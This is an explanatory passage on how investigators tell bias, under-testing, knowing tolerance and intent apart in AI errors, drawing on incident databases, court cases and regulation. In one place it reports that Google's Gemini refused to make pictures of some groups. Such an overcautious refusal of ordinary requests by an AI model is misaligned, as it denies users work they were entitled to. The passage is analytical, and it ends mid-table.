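A model trained on lopsided pictures may draw a white man nearly every time someone asks for "a doctor", even though the user could mean a doctor of any race. Tuning for variety was meant to correct this familiar problem. But a system that adjusts every picture of a person will also adjust "a German soldier in 1943", where history largely determines what the person should look like. A test plan that covered many occupations but only the present day would have missed this error. Adding a few dozen requests with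 a date and a place would probably have found it, since users did so within weeks.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the following month that the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing. This is consistent with Raghavan's account, which explained how the error arose, while Brin explained why it wasn't caught. A deliberate aim, a design that applied it too widely and a gap in testing all contributed.

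Some critics saw the refusals as proof that Google wanted to exclude white people. Raghavan denied that it had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. Google would be expected to deny this whether or not it was true, but the details support him to some extent. A company that sought to exclude white people would gain nothing from pictures of Black Nazis, which offended people of nearly every political opinion. The case is harder to judge if intent is strictly defined as an aim that a group be treated differently, because Google did want the system to take account of race so that open-ended requests would produce varied pictures. The tuning instructions and the examples that Google used to judge them would show how far that aim extended.

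### Telling ignorance, tolerance and intent apart

One way to separate knowing tolerance from intent is to ask whether the people responsible would have accepted a free and immediate fix. Police chiefs presumably would have, since the Home Office was already paying for new software, and so would Google. Whoever wrote Grok's instruction might have accepted a fix that kept South Africa out of conversations about baseball, but not one that removed the instruction, because they wanted it there. The Passport Office is harder to classify this way because it had something close to such an offer and didn't use it. Neglect explains that at least as well as a wish to reject dark-skinned applicants does, and better given that applicants with very light skin were affected too.

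The comparison works only if the records show what people wanted as well as what they did, so a written reason is valuable even when it is self-serving. The forces complained about lost leads, and the fall from 56% to 14% shows that they described the loss accurately. A reason first given after a journalist calls deserves less trust than one in a document that its writers expected nobody outside the organisation to read.

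Ignorance is harder to establish than knowledge. A single dated message can prove that someone knew, but investigators who find no such message may simply have missed it. Suppose it seems equally likely that a company did or did not know of a gap, and that if it knew, there is an 80% chance it left a single written trace. If the company knew, an investigator who sees a random quarter of the records has a 20% chance of finding that trace. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the company knew from 50% to 44%, or to 17% if she has seen all the records.

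Knowledge also has to reach the person who makes the decision. An engineer may note an error gap in a test log that the manager approving the release never opens. The company then has the information and the engineer knows about the gap, but the manager does not, perhaps by choice. The police case would look quite different if the draft findings had stayed with officials and never reached the police chiefs. Investigators should therefore ask for distribution lists and meeting notes as well as the test results.

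### Incident databases and their codes for causes

Few failures are so well documented in public. For most, the easiest source is an incident database, which collects reports of harm from many systems. The volunteer-supported AI Incident Database, for example, held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

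Its basic entries give a title, a date, the organisation that allegedly deployed the system and the people allegedly harmed. Volunteers and researchers can add codes for the type of harm, its technical cause and the intent behind the incident. Counting these codes might seem to show how often dataset bias causes discriminatory errors.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain how experts assign the codes for technical causes. An annotator first records what the system was meant to do, such as recognise faces, which is usually clear from the reports. She then uses earlier incidents with the same purpose, along with technical knowledge, to infer what methods the system probably used. Finally, she infers likely causes of the failure, such as "distributional bias", and marks each code as "known" or "potential".

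In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the codes were only "potential". The share for causes is probably higher, because this figure also covers purposes and methods. Incidents averaged 1.20 codes for purpose, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes. If all the purposes were known, about 61% of the codes for methods and causes were "potential". Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

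Because annotators list nearly four possible causes per incident on average, the number of incidents in which they list a cause can also exceed the number it caused. If they list insufficient training data as one of four possible causes of every face recognition failure, it will appear in 100% of those incidents even if it caused a quarter of them.

Annotators who infer causes from earlier incidents can also repeat earlier guesses. Suppose they attribute the first ten face recognition failures to skewed data, partly by guesswork. Those ten precedents make annotators more likely to choose the same explanation for the eleventh. After a hundred incidents the pattern may look strong, although most of it comes from the first ten guesses. The method is a reasonable way to suggest what an engineer should check, but it can't provide independent evidence of how common a cause is.

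The codes also cover only technical causes. An annotator could record that the police software performed poorly on Black women's faces, but would have no code for a council's decision to lower the threshold again. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

Codes for the stage of development can mislead in a similar way. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an entry from a separate collection, the AI Vulnerability Database, about a widely available program that classifies text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changes with the country named. Someone pointed this out on Twitter in March 2022, and the program's documentation now lists it as a known bias. The database places the entry under "deployment", where users meet the problem, but the program must have acquired the association earlier, in training. The dated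 tweet and the warning in the documentation are more useful, because they show that any company that adopted the program afterwards could have learned of the bias from the program's download page.

### How trackers record intent

Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the basic information and that people fill in the optional fields, including those for intent, inconsistently. Readers therefore can't infer anything from a blank intent field, including that an investigator looked for intent and found none.

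Even when the fields in an incident record are filled in, they may not distinguish intended harm from harm that was knowingly tolerated. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its categories, from MIT's AI Risk Repository, define a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The taxonomy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead records whether the developers designed the system to cause harm.

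These definitions give opposite answers for the police searches. After September 2024, police chiefs expected more false matches for Black women and accepted them to get leads, so the harm was "intentional" in MIT's sense. Under CSET's question it was unintentional, because nobody designed the software to do harm. Both answers are correct, but a reader who took "intentional" to mean that police chiefs wanted to target Black women would misunderstand the record. Records would avoid this if they had separate fields for whether someone knew about the outcome, whether someone wanted it, and which document supports each answer.

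### The bias in press reports and company statements

The AI Incident Database records the police searches as Incident 1305, and one of the two reports attached to it is a Guardian article published in the days after the Home Office released the test. The article reports the error rates, the commissioners' criticism and a Home Office spokesperson's assurance that the department had "already taken action". Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversed threshold the following week. A person or program that coded the incident from the first article would have had good reason to call it an unexpected technical fault. That record would describe the software correctly but omit the reversed threshold, the most important fact about the people involved.

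Aviation has long had compulsory incident reports with findings about causes, as Pittaras and McGregor point out. AI incident databases rely mostly on what journalists learn and what companies choose to admit, and this affects which explanations appear. A company can usually describe a technical fault at little risk, but admitting that managers knew about it makes a lawsuit more likely. Journalists have more reason to report a leaked memo than a sampling error, because the memo makes a better story.

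These influences don't cancel out in any predictable way. Suppose 200 systems have error gaps, and companies knowingly tolerated 100 of those gaps. Documents leak in five of those 100 cases, and the press covers all five along with 20 of the other 195. The database then has 25 incidents, five of them (20%) with evidence of knowing tolerance. If companies had knowingly tolerated only 10 of the 200 gaps, but documents leaked in half of those cases, the same coverage would again put five out of 25 in the database, even though the true share would be 5% instead of 50%.

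Counting entries is therefore a poor way to learn how often companies know about their error gaps. The dates of individual entries are more dependable. If a developer releases a face search program in 2027 with the same gap, the entry for the British police will show that anyone who looked could have learned of the danger by December 2025. To find out whether the developer looked, an investigator would again need the developer's own records.

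## How courts and regulators establish intent or neglect

A court can sometimes decide whether somebody broke the law without learning exactly how an error arose. The proof it needs depends on the type of case. In the United States, most discrimination cases concern disparate treatment or disparate impact. Other cases concern a duty to test, which can come from consumer protection law or, in Britain, from the duty of public bodies to consider equality.

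| Legal question | Main evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment: did someone treat people differently because of a protected characteristic? | A written rule, or circumstances that point to the reason for a decision | iTutorGroup |
| Disparate impact: did a neutral practice harm one group without sufficient justification? | Results by group, the practice that caused the difference, and possible alternatives | Apple Card, Workday |
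| Duty to test: did the organisation take the care that the law required? | What it checked, and when | South Wales Police, Rite Aid |

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviewed 15 American lawsuits, complaints and investigations. At least six had been settled by May 2025. Companies that settle usually admit nothing, so much of the public record consists of allegations that no court has tested.

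### Why intent need not mean hostility

Lawyers use "intent" to mean the reason behind a decision, whether or not that reason is dislike. The Los Angeles water and power department made female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct and the department was not hostile to women, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that it had discriminated by sex, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than many men. An employer that gave its hiring model each applicant's sex only to make the predictions more accurate would be in a similar position.

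A written rule is the clearest evidence of intent. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The software immediately rejected one applicant who entered her real date of birth. When she reapplied with a later date of birth but otherwise identical details, the company offered her an interview.

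This matched-pair test used only one pair, which would be weak evidence about a chatbot whose answers vary. But an investigator can check a suspected age rule against every application on file. If the software accepted a fifth of 54-year-old women, no 56-year-old women and a fifth of 56-year-old men, a written rule would be a far better explanation than skewed training data. A trained model would more often lower applicants' scores gradually with age, and would be unlikely to produce a cutoff at a different round-numbered age for each sex.

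According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup's software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case and denied wrongdoing. The software's age limits for men and women resemble the retirement ages that China then set for men and for women in office jobs, so whoever chose them may have copied a familiar rule. That would make hostility less likely, but it would not be a defence in the United States.

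### Inferring intent from circumstances

Most people who discriminate deliberately don't leave such a rule behind, so courts look at how they reached their decision. The leading case is *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb. Only 27 of the suburb's 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to change the zoning of the land. The Supreme Court held that a heavier effect on one race was a starting point, but that it would rarely prove intent by itself. It told judges to consider other evidence as well:

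- the historical background, especially earlier discriminatory decisions
- the sequence of events that led to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the usual reasons for such decisions
- what the decision-makers said at the time, including in minutes and reports

The developer failed to prove intent because the village had reserved the land for single-family homes since 1959, it had followed its usual procedure, and officials had talked almost entirely about zoning. An appeals court later held that the refusal to rezone could still violate the Fair Housing Act because of its effect. Facts that failed to prove disparate treatment could therefore still prove disparate impact.

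These factors apply as readily to software as to zoning. In a hypothetical case, a lender puts every new model through a fairness review. Applications from an immigrant neighbourhood double in March. In April a manager adds postcode to the model, skips the review, and writes to a colleague that the new customers are "not our kind of people". The timing, the skipped review and the message together are good evidence of masking, even though the code names no group and postcode may improve the predictions. An auditor could not detect the masking from the model's statistics alone. Without the message, a rush to meet a deadline might explain the rest.

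Foreseeing a harmful effect is also evidence of intent, but not proof. Massachusetts once gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators could hardly have missed the effect on women. The Supreme Court still upheld the preference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), holding that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm.

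In US law, knowingly tolerating discriminatory errors does not usually count as intent. Under that standard, a court would probably not have found that the British police chiefs who lowered the threshold for database searches again intended to discriminate, because their aim was to get more leads.

### Disparate impact and the Apple Card

A disparate impact case usually has three steps. The claimant shows that a particular practice harms one group disproportionately. The defendant can then justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the need with less harm. Motive doesn't matter. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that even a tool that an employer adopted to increase diversity can create liability if its results disadvantage a protected group.

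The 80% check on selection rates that is common in audits of hiring tools comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use. The check can conflict with tests of statistical significance. If an employer selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio of the rates is 67%, which fails the check, but the difference could easily be chance. If it selects 50% of half a million men and 49% of half a million women, the ratio is 98%, which passes, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Chien and colleagues write that courts generally want a difference that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and evidence that the practice caused it.

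The Apple Card investigation shows how such an analysis can clear a company. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services examined records for nearly 400,000 applicants in the state.

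A raw comparison of men's and women's limits would not have been enough, because the two groups may differ in income and debt. Investigators can use regression to compare people with similar finances. In its simplest form, they fit

$$\text{limit} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{woman} + \gamma \times \text{financial record} + \text{error}$$

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the financial record usually consists of several measures. If women's limits average $3,000 less than men's but $\beta$ is only −$50, differences in the financial records account for nearly all of the gap.

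The department's 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, could identify the reasons for its decision about each person who had complained to the department, such as credit score, debts or missed payments. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories, for example if one holds the loans and the other is only an authorised user of a card. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had left customers to guess at the reasons for its decisions.

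The result depends on which facts the regression holds constant. If a lender used a feature that disadvantaged women and did not predict repayment, holding that feature constant would hide the discrimination. If women have shorter credit histories because of past discrimination, holding credit history constant would also mean accepting that difference as legitimate. The Apple Card findings are therefore strong evidence against the accusation that the bank treated women worse than men with similar finances, but they don't show that credit scoring is fair to women in general.

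### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued the company in 2023 for intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and let the disparate impact claims proceed. At this stage, Judge Rita Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide whether they made a plausible case. Mobley argued that Workday knew of its tools' discriminatory effects. Following an appeals court's earlier decisions, Lin held that awareness was not enough to show intent, and that Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday wanted those effects. Mobley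 may ask to restore the claim if evidence exchanged in discovery reveals intent.

For the impact claims, Lin relied on the number of rejections, the range of employers, and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. One employer had rejected Mobley for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Another rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

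The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a machine made the decision, but doesn't show why. The 100 rejections are harder to assess. If a qualified applicant had a 5% chance of passing each screening, independently of the others, the probability of failing all 100 would be 0.6%. If the chance of passing were 2%, it would be 13%. People with the longest runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue. And if one program screened all the applications, it could have rejected Mobley everywhere for the same reason, which might be his race or a gap in his employment history. Lin only had to decide whether the allegations justified a search for better evidence, and they did.

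The case has grown since then, though no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two appeals courts elsewhere have accepted that argument. In June she allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

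Workday denies the allegations. It told Claims Journal that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products. The plaintiffs asked for the results of those tests, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep them secret. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. They recommend that other companies arrange their bias testing the same way.

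A company's own test results are the best evidence of whether it under-tested or knowingly tolerated errors, and this ruling may keep them out of court. Keeping the results secret is not evidence that they were bad, and some companies might stop testing if any plaintiff could read what they found. But Beeler ordered Workday to hand over demographic records of its own workforce. Workday uses its tools for its own hiring, so those records may show whether it had reason to suspect a disparity.

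### Missing models and missing group data

The plaintiffs also wanted data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from its customers. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Chien and colleagues found that companies often give investigators incomplete or inconsistent information because they kept poor records or are withholding evidence. By the time a case begins, the company may have replaced the model, and investigators may have to reconstruct the old one from fragments of code and logs. Many people never sue because they don't know that a company used an algorithm to assess them.

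Even complete files may lack the applicants' race. US law bars many lenders from collecting it, and the insurer Allstate, which Black and Hispanic customers accused of charging them more, kept no record of it. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. With only two groups, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{Black} \mid \text{name, area})}{P(\text{white} \mid \text{name, area})} = \frac{P(\text{Black} \mid \text{name})}{P(\text{white} \mid \text{name})} \times \frac{P(\text{area} \mid \text{Black})}{P(\text{area} \mid \text{white})}$$

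If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, the first ratio is 1. If the share of the country's Black population living in the applicant's area is four times the share of its white population living there, the second ratio is 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of four to one that the applicant is Black, which is a probability of 80%.

Misclassifying applicants' race can hide part of a gap in refusal rates. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones, and a fifth of the applicants whom investigators assign to each group belong to the other. If the misclassified applicants are typical of their real groups, the measured refusal rates will be 28% and 22%, so a ten-point gap will look like a six-point one. The method can also exaggerate a gap, because it most easily identifies Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and lenders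 may refuse these applicants more often than they refuse other Black applicants.

Mortgage lending is easier to investigate because federal law requires lenders to report data on their applicants, including race. Chien and colleagues describe how research using these public records helped borrowers bring a case against Navy Federal Credit Union. Researchers can use such data to find a gap in outcomes without access to the lender's model, but the data rarely include everything the lender knew about each applicant.

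### Losing a case for failing to check

A duty to test avoids some of these obstacles, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the software is biased. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

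The force had some evidence in its favour. A witness from the manufacturer said that the training photos covered men and women about equally and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company treated the details as a commercial secret. A police officer had analysed the people who triggered alerts, but he could not work out the rate of false alerts for each group because the system automatically deleted the data of everyone else. If ten of 100 false alerts were for Black people, their rate would be the same as everyone else's in a crowd that was 10% Black, but more than five times as high in a crowd that was 2% Black.

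The force also relied on officers to check each alert before acting, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for finding out whether the software was biased. A 2023 test of a later version by the National Physical Laboratory found no significant differences between groups at the stricter settings. A force can therefore break the law by failing to test its software for bias, even if the software might have passed.

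In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras compared shoppers with a database of suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not assessed the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false alerts afterwards. One supplier's contract disclaimed any promise that the system was accurate, which should have made a buyer more careful.

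Rite Aid's own alerts provided some of the evidence. Chien and colleagues recount from the complaint that the system produced over 900 alerts in five days for a single photo in the database. According to the FTC, the alerts came from more than 130 shops, including some in New York and Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited them all in that time, so most of the alerts must have been false. Both Rite Aid and an investigator could work this out without identifying any shoppers.

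The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. It used location because data on shoppers' race was missing. Rite Aid rejected the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. It settled by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition. The allegations, if true, are strong evidence of under-testing, but they don't show why the system made more false alerts in some areas. The cause might have been the software, the poor photos in the database or the way shops used the system.

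### When a fairer model was available

In the third step of a disparate impact case, the claimant may show that an equally accurate model would have done less harm. Retraining experiments by Cooper and colleagues suggest that such models often exist. Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect.

An unused fairer model is stronger evidence of neglect if the company could easily have found it. If one in 20 equally accurate models has half the error gap, a company that trains 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a small credit model, that might take an afternoon, and a company that never tried would have a poor excuse. The evidence of neglect is much weaker if each training run costs millions of dollars, or if researchers invented the necessary method only after the release. If the company found the fairer model and shelved it, it knew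 about the alternative, and an investigator should ask why it didn't use it.

Chien and colleagues point out that investigators lack efficient methods for finding such models, and an expert who seems to have found one can be mistaken. If 100 models all have a true error gap of four points, and a test set measures each gap with an independent standard error of one point, the smallest measured gap will be around 1.5 points, although none of the models is fairer than the others. The expert therefore has to test the chosen model on fresh data before claiming it is an improvement.

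The parties may also disagree about what "equally accurate" means. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the model trained on chronic conditions selected far more Black patients but was worse at finding the most expensive cases. A court might reject that model as an alternative if it measured accuracy by costs, but would prefer it if it measured accuracy by illness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue similarly in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that, because rearrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, a correction to COMPAS that seems to reduce accuracy may bring its predictions closer to actual offending. Critics reply that equalising error rates would mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes.

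Settlements seldom establish intent or neglect. Allstate denied the claims against it but agreed in 2007 to use a new pricing algorithm. The agreement shows that a replacement was possible, but not that it was as accurate as the old algorithm or that Allstate could have found it earlier.

### US law in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing them. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that an executive order generally does not change the law, and that courts have the final say on what each statute allows. The law on disparate impact therefore differs from one area to another.

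| Area | Status of disparate impact |
|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex and religion | Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and workers can still sue |
| Employment: age | The Supreme Court accepted it for employees in 2005, but lower courts disagree about job applicants |
| Housing | The Supreme Court accepted it in 2015, but the housing department has proposed dropping its own rules |
| Lending | A federal rule in force since July 2026 rejects it, and two lawsuits challenge that rule |
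| Programmes with federal funding: race and national origin | The Justice Department and several other agencies have removed it from their rules |

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes with federal funding. Other departments followed, including transport, interior, commerce and agriculture, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did the same on 24 July 2026. Private individuals could not take over enforcement because, according to the National Law Review, only the government has been able to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision in 2001.

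The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issued the lending rule, will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit against the rule in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* dates the department's housing proposal to 14 January 2026.

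States can still enforce their own laws. New Jersey, for example, has adopted new rules on disparate impact (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, went further by requiring developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, which is a standard for neglect.

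The change makes proof of intent much more important in federal investigations. A large error gap used to be enough to make a lender justify its model. Now the gap is one piece of circumstantial evidence, like the heavier racial effect in Arlington Heights. The Justice Department's rule still allows officials to use data on unequal outcomes "to help prove intentional discrimination", but they also need evidence suggesting a motive, such as a message, a skipped review or an unexplained change to the model. A lender that never tested its model, or that saw the gap and did nothing, may face little risk of federal enforcement.

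### The case for and against the change

Supporters of the change argue partly from the text of the laws. Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* summarises the CFPB's view that, on the best reading, the lending statute doesn't permit disparate impact claims. If so, the bureau had no authority to create them, however useful they were.

They also argue that disparate impact pushes organisations into disparate treatment. According to the executive order, employers have to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid being sued. New Haven, Connecticut, did something like this when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters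 who had done well. A company that chooses between models by comparing their results for each race might fear a similar lawsuit. Supporters add that groups can differ for reasons a company did not create, so unequal results alone are poor evidence that it did anything wrong.

Opponents reply that the legal test already allows for this. Harvard EELP says disparate-impact law never prohibited every unequal effect, since claimants need extensive statistics and must identify the policy responsible. If the policy has a legitimate goal, they must also show a less discriminatory way to achieve it. Opponents argue that a law limited to intentional discrimination can't reach neutral policies that carry forward the effects of past discrimination. They also object that the Justice Department changed its rules without asking for public comment.

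The textual argument against disparate impact is serious for lending, where the Supreme Court has never settled the question, but has little force for employment, where Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. On policy, the New Haven case shows that the pressure to balance numbers is real, while the Apple Card investigation shows that a company can go through a disparate impact analysis without being found liable. Losing the impact test would do more harm where software is involved, because a program can hurt thousands of people without anyone intending it. If the law covered only intent, the maker of a health score that underestimates Black patients' needs would have no legal reason to look for a better label.

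### UK and EU law

British and EU law similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, even if the motive is kind. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of state pension age swim for free, which meant women from 60 and men from 65. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither the UK nor the EU has retreated from this principle as far as the US has.

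The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to check their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Unlike the duty in the Bridges case, which binds public bodies, this one covers private companies.

The rules on proof differ more from American practice. In Britain and the EU, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. The *Danfoss* case (1989) applied this idea to a Danish employer whose employees could not tell how it had calculated their pay supplements. Women earned about 7% less than men on average. The European Court of Justice held that an employer in this position had to show that its pay system did not discriminate.

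The EU court later held that a rejected job applicant has no automatic right to see the employer's information about whom it hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it. A European company might therefore lose a case because it could not explain its hiring model, while the plaintiffs suing Workday still have to get the applicants' data from Workday's customers.

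## Weighing the evidence in a single incident

Whatever a court decides, the engineers who repair a model still need to know where the error arose, and their managers need to know which check missed it. For a single incident, an investigator can work through these questions in order:

1. Reproduce the error and measure the gap. Run the same inputs through the same version of the system, several times if its answers vary, and compare the error rates by group.
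2. Find the origin. List the possible origins, then change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the gap changes.
3. Find the escape point. Compare the test plan and results from before the release with the error that got through.
4. Establish who knew what, and when. Put the warnings, decisions and repairs in order of date, with the names of the people who received each warning.
5. Look for another explanation that predicts the same facts. If there is one, find an observation on which the two explanations differ.

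Public arguments about a discriminatory model error usually begin with the people involved. An investigator who also begins there may spend months trying to find out who wrote a discriminatory rule when no such rule ever existed.

Evidence can disappear quickly, so the investigator should secure it before anyone repairs the system. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the technical records to ask for, including the exact version, the inputs and outputs, and a log of changes to the training data and code. Some of these are soon deleted. When that paper was written, the AI company Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and its models' outputs for 30 days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*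 (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as who approved the release, what risks they assumed and how staff were supposed to pass on warnings.

### What would count against each explanation

An investigator learns most from an observation that one explanation predicts and the others don't. The table lists the observation that would count most strongly against each explanation.

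| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count most against it | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | The gap shrinks as developers add varied examples of the group | The gap survives retraining on plenty of varied examples | The developer |
| Label bias | Independent checks disagree with the recorded answers mainly for one group | Independent checks agree with the recorded answers equally well for every group | The developer, or whoever supplied the records |
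| Camera, lighting or another design choice | The gap changes with the equipment or settings, although the training data stays the same | The gap stays the same under every reasonable setting | Often anyone who can use the product |
| Deliberate rule | The output changes abruptly at a group boundary or on a particular date | A complete change history contains no such rule | The developer or operator |
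| Under-testing | No suitable test took place before the release | A dated report describes a suitable test | The developer, and sometimes the buyer |
| Knowing tolerance | A decision-maker received a warning and kept the system in use | The warning never reached that person, or a prompt repair followed it | Managers, and whoever sent the warning |
| Intent | Someone made choices that are hard to explain unless they wanted the gap | The same people tried to close the gap at a cost to themselves | The people involved, in their messages and minutes |

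Outsiders can often test cameras and settings themselves, but most of the other evidence belongs to the organisation under suspicion.

The four possible origins are competing explanations, though more than one may contribute. Under-testing, knowing tolerance and intent concern separate questions, so they don't belong in the same calculation.

### A photo checker that rejects darker-skinned users

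A hypothetical website checks whether users' photos are suitable for an identity card. It rejects 12% of darker-skinned users and 4% of lighter-skinned ones. To reproduce this, investigators ask 1,000 volunteers from each group to take photos with ordinary webcams. Staff make sure the photos follow the rules, so every rejection is an error. The software rejects 120 darker-skinned and 40 lighter-skinned volunteers. The gap is eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

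Before looking further, the investigators write down how likely they think each main origin is, based on similar incidents. They choose 60% for skewed data, 30% for the camera and lighting, and 10% for a deliberate rule. They then make three findings:

- They render the same faces in a range of skin tones, as a webcam would capture them. Rejections rise smoothly as the skin gets darker.
- They retrain the model on balanced data, and the gap survives.
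- They read the change history and find no rule that mentions skin tone or ethnicity.

Investigators estimate how likely each finding would be under each possible origin. Skewed data and poor lighting would both usually produce a smooth rise, while a rule would more often produce a jump. Balanced data should normally shrink a gap caused by skewed data, but would do little to shrink one caused by a bad camera. A change history would probably reveal a rule, unless someone had hidden it.

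Bayes' theorem combines these estimates. For each cause, the investigators multiply its starting probability by the likelihoods of the findings, $f_1$ to $f_3$, then divide by the total for all the causes:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid f_1, f_2, f_3) = \frac{P(\text{cause})\,P(f_1 \mid \text{cause})\,P(f_2 \mid \text{cause})\,P(f_3 \mid \text{cause})}{\text{sum of the same product over all causes}}$$

| | Skewed data | Camera and lighting | Deliberate rule |
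|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of a smooth rise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood that the gap survives balanced data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
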